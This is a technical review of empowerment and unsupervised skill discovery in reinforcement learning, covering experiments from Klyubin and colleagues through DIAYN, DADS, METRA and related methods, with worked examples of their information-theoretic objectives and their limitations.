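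The logarithm also matters when a move's outcome is uncertain. Suppose one move always leads to a place with 4 cells in reach, which is 2 bits of empowerment. Another leads with equal chance to a place with 1 cell in reach or one with 13, for an average of 1.85 bits. An agent that maximizes expected empowerment takes the first move, but the second puts 7 cells in reach on average and so gives a better chance of reaching a random goal.

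Finally, the horizon has to match the time the agent will have to reach its goal. Take two rooms of five cells by five, joined by a one-cell doorway in the middle of the shared wall. Within two steps, an agent can reach 9 cells from the doorway and 13 from the centre of either room. Within seven steps, it can reach all 51 cells from the doorway but only 40 from a room's centre. An agent with a two-step horizon would therefore wait in the centre of a room, even when it will have seven steps and the doorway would be better.

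Klyubin and colleagues use long horizons to explain specific goals by the same principle. A predator that chases prey uses time and energy, which reduces its options in the short run, but eating the prey lets it live and act for longer. As the horizon gets longer, though, the principle gets closer to the claim that animals do what keeps them alive.

Even when all these conditions hold, the proof establishes only what the agent can reach. Once the agent knows the goal, it still has to work out how to reach it.

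### Mazes, poles and bicycles

Klyubin and colleagues first tested empowerment in a 10-by-10 maze, where they compared each cell's empowerment with its average shortest-path distance to all other cells. Ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, or about 23 to 85 reachable cells, and was generally higher in cells with shorter average distances. The comparison makes the same assumption as the proof, because the average gives every destination equal weight. Klyubin and colleagues note that the two measures would diverge if a predator roamed the maze. The predator would not change the average distance, but it would affect empowerment, provided that the model treats being eaten as the end of all influence.

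Objects also affect empowerment in a reasonable way. The box that the agent could push raised it nearby, and an immovable box lowered it slightly, from 5.93 bits to as little as 5.86, because it blocked some paths. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone calculated three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid. Empowerment rose where a passenger was waiting and, when the passenger was in the taxi, at the destination. A taxi driver would have to visit both places, though part of the rise at the destination came from the simulator returning the taxi to the centre after each delivery.

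The best-known demonstrations use simulated machines that fall over or hang down unless something controls them. The cart and pole are from the 2008 paper, and the other three are from Jung and colleagues.

| System | Choices at each step | Look-ahead | Sequences | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a moving cart | Push left or right | 10 actions | 1,024 | Keeps the pole upright |
| Pendulum with a weak motor | Five motor forces | 3 actions | 125 | Swings up and balances |
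| Bicycle at constant speed | Shift weight or turn the handlebar, either way, or do nothing | 3 actions | 125 | Stays up from a wide range of starting leans |
| Acrobot, a two-part gymnast with a motor only at the hips | Full force either way, or a ready-made balancing action | 5 actions | 243 | Swings up into a handstand and holds it |

In all four cases, the program always moved towards higher empowerment, without any reward for balancing. Jung and colleagues found that the pendulum's path was nearly the same as the fastest possible swing-up, which they calculated by dynamic programming from an explicit cost function. This is impressive because dynamic programming has to spread information about the goal through the whole state space, whereas the empowerment calculation looked only three actions ahead.

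The cart and pole show why empowerment can stand in for the goal of balancing, though the two don't match exactly. If the pole leans beyond a critical angle, no sequence of pushes changes where it ends up, and empowerment drops to zero. But a pole that leans to one side while swinging back up scores up to 0.07 bits more than an upright one. The program still balanced the pole because it couldn't reach those leaning states by its own actions.

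### What the designers supplied

The program had no goal, but it had a lot of other help, most importantly a model of the dynamics. In these balancing experiments, the designers gave it the equations of motion, so it could work out the result of every action sequence before acting. Klyubin and colleagues call this a "detachable" world model, one that lets an agent return to a situation and try something else. They consider the need for such a model a disadvantage of empowerment compared with rewards that an agent can calculate from its experience as it acts.

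Jung and colleagues also had to set the look-ahead, the length of each action and the amount of added noise. These settings depend on one another, and the only way they knew to choose them for a new system was trial and error. For the bicycle, they defined a lean of more than 12 degrees as a fall, after which no action had any effect, so falling scored zero.

The acrobot had the most help. Two of its three actions applied full force, one in each direction, which is enough to swing up but not to balance. The third came from a standard controller that the designers had calculated for the handstand position. Far from the handstand, this third action also amounts to full force one way or the other, so it adds no new outcomes, and the program still had to get near the handstand by itself. Near the handstand, the third action differs from the other two, so five-step sequences can have up to 243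 different effects instead of 32. The third action may therefore have raised the empowerment of the handstand, which was the position the designers hoped to see.

The choice of tasks also helped. Jung and colleagues say that empowerment is particularly suited to problems where the aim is to keep a system "alive" in some region for as long as possible. On such problems, the state a designer would choose as the goal is also the state with the most control. The experiments provide good evidence that empowerment finds these states without a reward, but much less evidence about tasks where the goal state offers no unusual degree of control.

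In a further pendulum experiment, Jung and colleagues had the agent learn a model of the pendulum's dynamics from its own experience instead of giving it one. They report that it could find the balancing behaviour without sampling every part of the state space. But empowerment was only part of the reason the agent explored. When the model's prediction for an action was uncertain, the program moved that action's score towards the highest possible value so that the agent would try it.

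### Changing the body and the world

An agent can also gain control by changing its equipment. Klyubin and colleagues placed a simulated agent on a grid with a signal source and let an evolutionary algorithm arrange up to 20 detectors around the agent, with four-step empowerment as the only measure of fitness. If the agent started within 11 cells of the source, the best sensors were compact clusters that showed roughly where the source was. If it started farther away, the best sensors were thin arcs that showed only the source's direction.

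In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) instead let the agent alter its surroundings. They wanted to know why structures reflect the bodies of their builders. An explorer who found Machu Picchu, for example, would know from its stairs and doorways that humans had lived there. The researchers placed their agent in a three-dimensional world of blocks inspired by Minecraft, where it chose its actions by empowerment.

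Agents with different bodies changed their worlds in recognizably different ways. In a world with hazards, the agent first secured its survival and then made more of the world accessible. This is the strongest support for step 2, because the agent created new options as well as moving to where it already had them.

As with the pendulum, the agent had an exact model of the consequences of its actions, and it also knew the full state of the world. The calculation counted only the agent's final location, so a block mattered only if it changed where the agent could go. An agent would have a reason to build a staircase, for example, but no reason to build a statue.

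To save time, Salge and colleagues tried a random sample of action sequences and counted the different places where the sequences ended. This method can miss places that few sequences lead to. If 91% of sequences end in one place and 1% in each of nine others, a sample of 100 finds fewer than seven of the ten places on average. The randomness of the sampling was sometimes useful, because it led agents to adapt to the same difficulties in different ways.

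### Control and causal knowledge

All these agents except the pendulum learner began with a correct model. An experiment in the 2008 paper suggests that empowerment might help an agent build one. A Sony AIBO robot dog lay on a desk, tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. The experimenters sometimes put a book in front of the robot, which changed how each tilt affected the reading.

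Klyubin and colleagues then searched for a two-state memory, driven only by the robot's own actions and readings, that would raise the robot's empowerment the most. Where knowing whether the book was there made a significant difference to empowerment, the search tended to find a memory that did almost as well as being told. The robot had no concept of a book, but it gained empowerment by keeping track of whatever was hiding or revealing part of its control.

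Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, turn this idea into a general theory of learning. They start from the interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if changing X would change Y. An agent that seeks empowerment looks for actions that, when varied, produce matching changes in outcomes, so it looks for causal relations. In their view, an accurate causal model necessarily raises empowerment, and raising empowerment leads to a more accurate model.

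The theory is appealing because it explains why learners experiment. In standard Bayesian accounts, a learner infers causes from data, but there are too many possible causal models to search, and these accounts don't explain why a learner would seek out particular data, as children plainly do. In one classic study, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a three-month-old's foot to a mobile, and the infants kicked to make it move. In related research, infants alternated between kicking and lying still, which moves the mobile less but shows what the kicking does. Infants also smiled and cooed when an effect depended on their own actions, but not when it happened regardless of what they did.

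However, "necessarily" is too strong in both directions. A better model increases an agent's control only if ignorance was limiting it. Learning that the moon causes the tides, for example, doesn't let anyone move the moon. An agent can also gain control without learning anything, for instance by walking out of a corner. Yiu and colleagues themselves point out that people can gain control by adding causal relations to the world, as when an engineer connects a pedal to a car's engine.

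The claim also applies only to effective empowerment, because learning does not change potential empowerment. Yiu and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in the formal theory, where researchers usually treat empowerment as a property of environment states and leave out the agent's internal model.

Researchers tested whether people recognize empowerment by showing 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned one star into another. Each machine had a small, a medium and a large slot. The fixed machine gave the same size of star whichever slot was used, the random machine gave random sizes, and the graded machine gave a star that matched the size of the slot. When empowerment is calculated over the three slots, only the graded machine has any, at 1.58 bits. The fixed machine has none because its output never varies, and the random machine has none because the choice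 of slot doesn't affect which size comes out.

The researchers then added an extra-small slot to every machine and asked for a star smaller than any so far. The right slot was on the graded machine, and 81% of adults and 46% of children chose it, where the researchers put chance at a third. When asked for hats of different sizes, adults chose a suitable slot 87% of the time and children 56%. Participants also did better than chance when they had to produce bright and dim light bulbs.

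These results show that children and adults can work out which machine gives control and use it when they need a particular result. But this isn't evidence that they value control for its own sake, because in most of these tasks the graded machine was the reliable way to do what the experimenter asked.

Asking people which machine they would keep tests this view more directly. For work, which meant making new kinds of things, 75% of adults and 49% of children kept the graded machine, the only one that offered control. For play, 59% of adults chose it but only 31% of children did. An intrinsic reward for control should matter most in play, which has no set task, yet the children's choices were spread evenly over the three machines. Children also used the random machine more than adults did in the earlier tasks. Yiu and colleagues suggest that this may be noise in the children's answers, or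 that children are especially sensitive to information gain.

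## The view that agents should first learn many distinguishable skills

An agent in the middle of a room can reach more goals than an agent in the corner, but only if it knows how to get to them. In the balancing experiments, the designers supplied that knowledge as equations of motion. Researchers in unsupervised skill discovery want the agent to acquire it by practice. In their view, training without a task should produce a repertoire, a set of behaviours that the agent can carry out on demand. When given a task, the agent can then choose the most suitable behaviour, carry out several in sequence or use one as a starting point for further learning. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which applied this idea to a small four-legged robot, justifies learning many skills on the grounds that a large and varied repertoire is more likely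 to contain a useful one.

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) add practical arguments in *Diversity is All You Need*. Practice often takes almost no effort, whereas a person may have to judge every reward, so it makes sense for an agent to learn as much as possible before it needs rewards. When the only reward comes from reaching a distant goal, an agent that tries single actions at random may never get there, and skills that last many steps shorten the search. Gregor and colleagues had also pointed out that an agent with one skill for each outcome has far fewer options to choose from than one that considers every action sequence.

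Gregor and colleagues hoped that mutual information would give researchers a common measure for agents without a task, as likelihood does for models of data. They also thought the aim should be control rather than understanding, because an agent can often control its environment well without being able to predict it.

Seeking empowered states changes where the agent is, while learning skills changes what it can do from a starting point that usually stays the same. Skill learning therefore raises only effective empowerment. An agent that always starts in a corner can learn excellent skills for leaving it, but its reward doesn't favour starting in the middle. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues note that their objective can still count as a form of empowerment, for an agent whose "actions" are whole skills.

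### VIC, DIAYN and DADS

Three methods from 2016 to 2019 established this approach: Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), by Gregor and colleagues; DIAYN, named after the initials of *Diversity is All You Need*; and DADS, which Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*. All three draw a code z, run the corresponding skill and reward the agent when the code has a recognizable effect, but they differ in where they measure that effect.

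| Method | Information to maximize | Where the code must show | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIC | I(Z; final state \| start) | The state where the skill ends | q(z \| start, final state) |
| DIAYN | I(Z; S) | Every state the skill visits | q(z \| s) |
| DADS | I(Z; S′ \| S) | Each step, given where it began | q(s′ \| s, z) |

VIC uses the variational bound from earlier with a code z in place of the action sequence. The agent runs a skill until it terminates, a classifier guesses the code from the start state s₀ and the final state s_f, and the reward is log q(z|s₀,s_f) − log p(z|s₀). Gregor and colleagues tried this with 30 equally likely codes on a grid where the agent has a 20% chance of a random push after each step. The agent learned skills that went to different small areas. The highest possible reward was log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits. They also proposed an "implicit" version without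 separate codes, but *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) shows that its reward is biased in random environments, so training settles on suboptimal solutions.

DIAYN makes three changes. Its classifier looks at every state, so the agent gets a reward at each step and not only at the end. DIAYN also keeps all codes equally likely. VIC learns how often to use each code, and Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues found that this concentrates practice on skills that are already distinctive. On a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, VIC soon sampled only a handful of skills. Finally, DIAYN encourages each skill to act as randomly as it can while remaining recognizable. The full objective is

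H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)

and the reward for the first two terms is

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.25, so the reward depends only on the probability the classifier gives to the skill that is running.

| Classifier's probability for the running skill | Reward, bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.49 |
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −1.32 |

The agent gets zero reward when the guess of its skill is only as good as chance, and a negative reward when the state looks like one that another skill would visit. The DIAYN paper uses natural logarithms instead of base 2, which multiplies every reward by 0.69 but doesn't change how the rewards rank.

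Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues prove that, on a simple grid, the best solution divides the states evenly among the skills, and each skill spreads its time uniformly over its own share. In a room of 100 cells, four skills would get 25 cells each. Skills can still overlap. When the agent started in a hallway that led to a large room, all the skills went down the hallway, where they were indistinguishable, because they could get more reward once they had separated in the room. On simulated robots, their method, DIAYN, learned to run, hop and do flips. The four-legged Ant robot learned to jump and to walk along many curves, but never in a straight line.

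DADS writes the mutual information the other way round, as H(S′|S) − H(S′|S,Z). The learned model therefore predicts the next state from the current state and the skill. The reward compares that prediction with the average prediction for L randomly drawn skills:

r = log [ q(s′|s,z) / ( (1/L) Σ q(s′|s,zᵢ) ) ]

If the model gives the observed step a probability of 0.6 under the current skill and 0.2 on average under the others, the reward is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The reward is highest when a skill's steps are predictable and other skills would not have taken them. Sharma and colleagues wanted predictable skills so that the agent could plan with them. Modeling one gait of a four-legged robot is much easier than modeling everything the robot might do. Given a task, the agent simulates sequences of skills, runs the first skill of the best sequence, and then plans again.

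The DADS reward approximates the mutual information in its objective, I(Z; S′|S). The two differ, for example, when the skills have moved into separate parts of the world. The current state then already reveals which skill is running, so the next state adds no information and I(Z; S′|S) is zero. The reward can still be high because it compares the step with what skills drawn from the whole repertoire would do in the same state, including skills that never go there. Sharma and colleagues adopted this approximation because the exact comparison is intractable. It probably helps, since the exact quantity would not reward skills for moving differently once they had separated.

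### Distinguishable but nearly motionless

Suppose the Ant has 16 skills. It could learn to walk to 16 different places, or it could stand still and hold one leg at 16 slightly different heights. If the classifier can tell the heights apart, both repertoires carry 4 bits, and the second is much easier to learn.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, ran DIAYN and DADS on the Ant with continuous codes and no special preparation of the inputs, and both learned only to strike poses. This happened because rescaling a variable, or applying any other invertible transformation to it, doesn't change its mutual information with another variable. A difference of one millimetre therefore counts as much as one of a kilometre, provided that the classifier can detect it. Infinitely many repertoires score equally well, and training tends to find the easiest.

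The classifier makes this worse, just as a poor decoder distorts an empowerment estimate. A robot that receives 1.49 bits a step for a familiar pose may receive nothing in a state the classifier has not been trained on, so exploring can reduce its reward until the classifier has learned from the new states.

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues anticipated this problem, writing that a slight difference in states is enough to distinguish two skills. They included the random actions to push skills further apart. Randomness obscures small differences, so skills must differ more to remain distinguishable. The poses on the Ant suggest that this effect is too weak.

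Many researchers instead showed the classifier only the robot's x and y coordinates. The robot is then no longer rewarded for holding different poses and has to move to different places. This works, but a person has decided in advance that only location matters, and the robot gets no reward for learning anything else. Choosing what the classifier sees is a choice of sensor, which affected empowerment in the same way when Klyubin and colleagues included or omitted the box.

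### Rewarding distance

Another response is to reward skills for how far apart they are. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2019) had agents practise reaching the most distant goals they could, and they travelled further with the resulting skills than with DIAYN's. The paper acknowledges that this measure favours a method that maximizes distance.

Park, Choi and colleagues reached a similar idea by taking VIC's reward apart. Let φ be a learned function that turns a state into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and let z be a vector of the same length. Suppose that the classifier's guess is a Gaussian distribution centred on φ(s_T) − φ(s₀), the change between the start and the end of the episode. Apart from a constant, VIC's reward is then

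(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z − ½‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖²

The first term is large when the agent moves a long way in the direction z, and the second penalizes moving a long way in any direction. LSD keeps the first term and drops the second. The first term alone could grow without limit if φ scaled up its outputs, so LSD requires that ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y. The agent can then get a large reward only by making a large change in the state.

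This makes the definition of distance important. The straight-line distance between two states depends on units, because it adds metres of travel to radians of joint rotation, and it may be meaningless between two camera images. *COLLIE* (2026) describes an alternative from 2023, the controllability-aware method, which defines the distance between successive states as the negative logarithm of an estimated transition probability. A step with an estimated probability of one half has a length of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a length of 10 bits. The agent gets the most reward for transitions with low estimated probability, which leads it to states it has rarely visited.

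Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, chose temporal distance, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. This number depends only on how the environment works, so it is the same whether the agent sees coordinates or pixels. METRA's objective is

maximize E[ Σ (φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t))·z ], with ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for any two states one step apart

The intermediate terms of the sum cancel, leaving (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z for the whole episode. If z has length 1, this total can't exceed the number of steps on the shortest path from s₀ to s_T. The total reward is at most 10 for reaching a pose 10 steps away, however recognizable the Ant's pose is, but it can be up to 200 for reaching a place 200 steps away. With four skills, DIAYN's reward is at most 2 bits per step in either case.

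METRA replaces mutual information with the Wasserstein dependency measure. Both compare the joint distribution of skills and states with the distribution they would have if they were independent. The Wasserstein measure depends on how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other, so it accounts for the distance between states, which mutual information ignores.

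METRA is also not designed to visit every state. Park, Rybkin and Levine note that an agent rewarded only for novelty can keep finding new combinations of joint angles while staying in the same place. With a two-dimensional latent vector, METRA learns the two dimensions along which states are furthest apart in time. A walking robot therefore usually learns to run in all directions but does not try every leg position. The researchers report that METRA was, to their knowledge, the first method to discover varied ways of moving for simulated four-legged and humanoid robots from pixels without a task reward.

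METRA's use of distance solves the problem of static skills by assuming that differences between states matter more when they take more steps to produce. This assumption is broader than a choice of x and y coordinates, but it suits walking better than fine work with the hands. Turning a screw by a few degrees takes very few steps, so METRA gives little reward for learning it.

### Whether METRA still maximizes information

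Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that mutual information skill learning (MISL) can explain most of METRA's success, although METRA had seemed to show that mutual information was the wrong objective.

METRA is supposed to limit the length of the latent step between every pair of adjacent states to 1, but its program enforces this limit only on average. After long training on the Ant, the average squared length of a latent step was 0.988, with individual steps spread around that value. The bound of one unit of reward per step is therefore only approximate.

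They then compared METRA's way of learning φ with a contrastive lower bound on the information between a skill and a transition:

I(S,S′; Z) ≥ E[(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z] − E[log E exp((φ(s′) − φ(s))·z′)]

Here z is the code that was running, and the inner E averages over randomly drawn codes z′. METRA has the same first term, and Zheng and colleagues prove that its constraint is a second-order approximation of the other term. When they replaced METRA's loss with this bound, the Ant covered as much ground as before.

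The policy, however, maximizes only the first term. When Zheng and colleagues added the other term back to the policy's reward, their method failed to discover skills. This happened because the term is roughly ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖²/2d for small latent steps and codes of length 1 in d dimensions, so subtracting it penalizes long steps, as the term that LSD removed from VIC did. Zheng and colleagues interpret the remaining reward as a lower bound on an information bottleneck, I(S,S′; Z) − I(S,S′; φ(S′) − φ(S)).

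Contrastive successor features (CSF) learns φ directly from the contrastive bound. For each action, it also learns a vector ψ that predicts the total future change in φ, with later changes counting for less. The value of an action for skill z is ψ·z. CSF is simpler to implement than METRA and performed about as well on six simulated tasks, with ten training runs each.

This shows that researchers can build a competitive method from mutual information without using Wasserstein distance, but not that mutual information is enough. The policy's reward subtracts another term from the information, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that maximizing information alone may be insufficient. The method also depends on scoring a skill by the dot product (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z. The three other scoring functions they tried for the same bound all performed very poorly. The form of the reward therefore seems to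 explain much of why the skills make the agent travel.

### Skills tied to where the agent learned them

*Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems in methods such as METRA that better objectives don't fix.

The meaning of a code changes during training, which causes a problem when programs save time by reusing old experience. A stored walk might carry a code that meant "north" when the agent made the walk but means "east" now that φ has changed, and the program would still learn from the old label. Park, Oh and colleagues replace the old code with the direction of φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) under the current φ, so that each walk gets the code that now describes it best. But φ could then give every walk the same label, and every walk would match its label perfectly. H(Z) could not fall when codes were drawn from a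 fixed distribution, but it can fall with relabeling, so they add a term that spreads the labels evenly over all directions.

The other problem is that the skills are learned from a fixed starting point. Park, Oh and colleagues trained METRA's skills from the origin and then ran them from other places, where the same skill code produced different paths. When a controller chose among METRA's humanoid skills to reach random goals, it succeeded 52% of the time from the usual start but only 4% from random starts. The skills depended on the robot's absolute position, which matters little for walking. The new method, GenDa, hides most of this information from the policy, and its success rate fell only from 83% to 68%. On a four-legged robot it still fell from 78% to 35%. These are averages over four training runs, but METRA's drop is too large to be explained by chance. High effective empowerment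 at one state is evidently a poor predictor of effective empowerment a few metres away.

Park, Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective, like METRA's, favours large movements and makes precise manipulation harder to learn. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) addresses the related problem that a skill may change much more than a task requires. An earlier method, DUSDi, rewarded mutual information between a skill and one chosen variable and penalized mutual information between the skill and everything else. *Focused Skill Discovery* shows that this doesn't always work, because the penalty doesn't directly limit side effects. For example, if every skill knocks over and breaks the same vase, the broken vase doesn't indicate which skill was running, so the mutual information and the penalty are both zero.

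*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) questions whether skill learning should come first. METRA and CSF train skills and then a controller to use them, whereas the paper's agent, Wayfarer, learns both together. The choices it makes in pursuing its task determine the experience it learns skills from, and the new skills change what it can choose next. Such an agent can concentrate on skills that matter for its task, but it doesn't learn a repertoire independently of any task.

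### What a perfect repertoire would contain

All these difficulties concern training. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) asked in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* how useful the skills would be if training perfectly maximized I(S; Z).

ρ(s) describes a policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. In a world with three states, the three shares add up to 1, so every policy is a point in a triangle. Not every point is achievable, but any mixture of two achievable points is. The achievable points form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners.

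If the reward depends only on the state, a policy's average reward is Σ ρ(s) r(s). This sum is always highest at some corner of the polytope, and every corner is best for some reward function. A complete repertoire would therefore need one policy for every corner.

The mutual information is the average divergence between each skill's state distribution and the distribution ρ̄ of the whole repertoire:

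I(S; Z) = Σ p(z) KL(ρ(·|z) ‖ ρ̄)

Maximizing this over p(z) is the same problem as finding a channel's capacity, with policies as the inputs and states as the outputs. Therefore, as with actions in the Blahut–Arimoto example, every policy in use is equally far from the average, and no unused policy is further away. The furthest points of a polytope are always corners, so every skill is a corner and is the best policy for some reward.

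However, the repertoire can leave out other corners. Suppose a robot moves between three rooms by pressing one of three buttons on a teleporter. Each button sends the robot to each room with a fixed probability, whichever room it is in. Over a long run, the achievable points form a triangle, and the robot reaches each corner by always pressing the same button.

| Button | Time in A | Time in B | Time in C | Divergence from the average, bits | Share of the repertoire |
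|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.447 | One half |
| 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.447 | One half |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.064 | None |

The repertoire with the most information uses buttons 1 and 2 equally and never uses button 3. If the task is to spend time in room C, button 3 is twice as good as either learned skill. More codes would not help, because the extra skills would copy the first two. A controller that switches between the two skills would not help either, because both send the robot to C one time in ten.

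Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine prove that such omissions occur in general. A world with |S| states and |A| actions can have up to |A|^|S| corners, but the repertoire contains at most |S| distinct skills unless many corners happen to be equally far from the average. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at most 10 skills for up to 1,024 corners.

Their main theorem is more favourable. Instead of choosing a finished skill, the agent starts from a state distribution ρ and adapts it to a reward that an adversary has picked. The adapted distribution is ρ*, and the agent's total loss is

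(best possible reward − reward under ρ*) + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ)

The bracketed term is the regret, and the divergence is the penalty for adapting. The starting point with the smallest worst-case loss is ρ̄, the average over the repertoire, which the agent can produce by drawing a skill at random and running it. With this starting point, the worst-case loss equals the maximum mutual information.

Both results follow from the fact that maximizing information minimizes the distance from the average, ρ̄, to the furthest policy. Similarly, if a fire station is placed to minimize the longest journey to any house, only the most remote houses determine its location. The learned skills correspond to those houses, and the omitted policies to closer ones. In the teleporter example, the average spends 45% of its time in A, 45% in B and 10% in C. Adapting it fully to button 3 takes only 0.064 bits, whereas adapting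 it to either learned skill takes 0.447. If the repertoire used all three buttons equally, the average would be even closer to button 3, but the most needed for any policy would rise to 0.455 bits.

The theorem therefore supports only the claim that a repertoire can be a good starting point for learning. It assumes that the agent can move directly from one state distribution to another, with a difficulty equal to the divergence between them. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine call this idealized, because a real agent has to gather data and change the weights of a network, and two policies that visit similar states can differ greatly in how hard they are to learn. The guarantee also concerns the worst possible reward, so a designer who expected most tasks to involve room C would do better to start with button 3.

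The theorems don't establish how much a controller can do by combining skills. On the open grid, four skills that each walk in one compass direction are the best policies for very few goals, but an agent can reach any cell by switching between them at the right moments. With the teleporter, no combination of the learned skills improves on 10% in room C. Both sets contain good skills, but they differ in what an agent can reach by combining them, which I(S; Z) does not measure.

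## The view that information about outcomes is not competence

Empowerment and skill learning both reward an agent for outcomes that an observer could tell apart. Sceptics accept the mathematics but doubt that it measures competence, which they take to mean being able to bring about outcomes that matter. Choosing whether to leave a burning building carries one bit, and so does choosing whether a light switch is up or down, because the formula has no term for how much an outcome matters.

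### Ten switches and an open grid

Suppose an agent can spend its time either at a panel of ten on-off switches or on an open grid, but not both. At the panel, it can toggle one switch or none at each step. On the grid, it can move one cell in any of four directions or stay. Nothing is random, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of end states the agent can reach.

| Steps | Switch patterns | Bits | Grid cells | Bits |
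|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 3.46 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 638 | 9.32 | 61 | 5.93 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 221 | 7.79 |
| 23 | 1,024 | 10 | 1,105 | 10.11 |

With a ten-step horizon, the agent can set the switches to any pattern, because no pattern needs more than ten toggles. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore goes to the panel and gives up free movement, even if the switches don't operate anything.

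The grid's empowerment exceeds the panel's at 23 steps, but lengthening the horizon doesn't reliably fix the problem, because each extra switch doubles the number of patterns. With twenty switches, the grid needs a horizon of 724 steps to exceed the panel. The result depends just as much on the sensor. If the sensor reports only how many switches are on, the panel has 11 outcomes and 3.46 bits of empowerment. If it reports only the agent's location, the panel has zero bits.

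The panel's advantage comes from having many separate things that stay as the agent leaves them. Each one multiplies the number of possible combinations, whereas the number of grid cells the agent can reach grows only with the square of the time. The panel also has 11 actions to the grid's five, but a large number of actions isn't needed. An agent that writes a 0 or a 1 in a notebook at each step has only two actions, and after ten steps it can have produced any of 1,024 pages.

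A supporter of empowerment can reply that the panel deserves its score if someone is as likely to want a particular switch pattern as a particular cell. This reply again assumes that all goals are equally likely. Anyone who knows that the switches do nothing would reject this assumption, but that knowledge has to come from outside the formula.

Belikov argues that agents can get stuck on objects such as a switch with many settings, which is easy to operate and responds immediately and predictably. He calls this problem "camping on a toy", compares it to compulsive gaming, and thinks every information-based reward has some version of it. For instance, an agent that seeks information gain could keep rolling a fair die, because each roll resolves 2.58 bits of uncertainty. An agent that seeks empowerment by changing the pixels of an image has no reason to draw anything recognizable, since pictures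 that look like noise are just as distinguishable from one another. Belikov argues from the definitions of these rewards and reports no experiment in which an agent got stuck.

### Control over the wrong variables

The simplest reply is to leave the switches out of the sensor, as Klyubin and colleagues could leave out the box. This works, but it means the designer has decided that switches don't matter. For a robot in an office building, the same decision might also hide the buttons that call the lift.

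Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, propose that the agent can learn what to ignore. A skill classifier uses the start state and a later state to predict which skill the agent ran. It has to keep whatever information helps to identify the skill, and it can discard the rest. The forward representation is the information it keeps about the start state, and describes what the agent can do next. The backward representation is the information it keeps about the later state, and describes how the agent could have got there.

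Their analysis divides the state into three parts. For a robot in a building, y might be the robot's position, w a door that opens and closes on a timer, and e the changing daylight. The robot's actions affect only y, but the door affects where the robot can go, and the daylight affects nothing else:

p(s′|s,a) = p(y′|y,w,a) p(w′|w) p(e′|e)

Bastankhah and colleagues prove that at least one set of skills maximizes empowerment while ignoring e. The later daylight carries no information about which skill ran, because no skill affects it. Reacting to the daylight doesn't help either, since for any policy that reacts to it, another that ignores it reaches the same positions equally often. Other optimal skills may still react to daylight, so the proof that the representation ignores it also requires the agent to choose policies whose actions depend as little as possible on the state.

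This approach has an advantage over learning from recorded behaviour. If a recorded robot reacted to daylight, its actions are correlated with the daylight, and a model trained on the recordings can wrongly treat the daylight as relevant. An agent that maximizes control collects data that need not contain this correlation.

Bastankhah and colleagues added noise variables to a simulated maze, the Ant robot and a kitchen that the agent sees as images, and then trained METRA. The learned representation varied at least about 1,000 times more with the real variables than with the noise. Agents that learned tasks from this representation earned substantially more reward than agents that learned from the noisy observations directly. METRA rewards distance as well as information, so these results support the theory only indirectly.

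The method needs neither a task reward nor a list of relevant variables, so it relies on little designer knowledge. But it removes only what the agent can't influence, which empowerment never counted. The ten switches are controllable, so they belong to y. Another of the paper's theorems implies that they stay in the representation. If the part of the world that matters for control is deterministic, and if, for any two of its states, the agent can reach either one in n steps from some common starting point, then the backward representation distinguishes all those states. The panel meets both conditions with ten steps, so all 1,024 patterns remain distinct.

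In a summary for general readers, Bastankhah and colleagues write that a robot should attend to walls and doors, not to the colour of the floor. But if the robot could repaint the floor, the colour would count too. Ji and colleagues found that the results of maximizing empowerment are sensitive to how the agent represents the world, and they leave open how the two are related.

### What lies beyond the horizon

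Anything that takes longer than the horizon has no effect on empowerment. In Belikov's minimal case, a device shows nothing after the first of two button presses, and after the second it shows whether the two presses differed. An agent that looks one step ahead and doesn't remember its first press has no control at either step, but over both steps together it has one bit of control.

The switch panel can make this failure fatal. Suppose every step uses one unit of battery, the only charger is 15 steps away, and the agent looks ten steps ahead. Its empowerment at the panel is 10 bits whether it has 100 units left or ten, and 9.32 bits when it has five. Its empowerment starts to fall only after it has too little energy to reach the charger.

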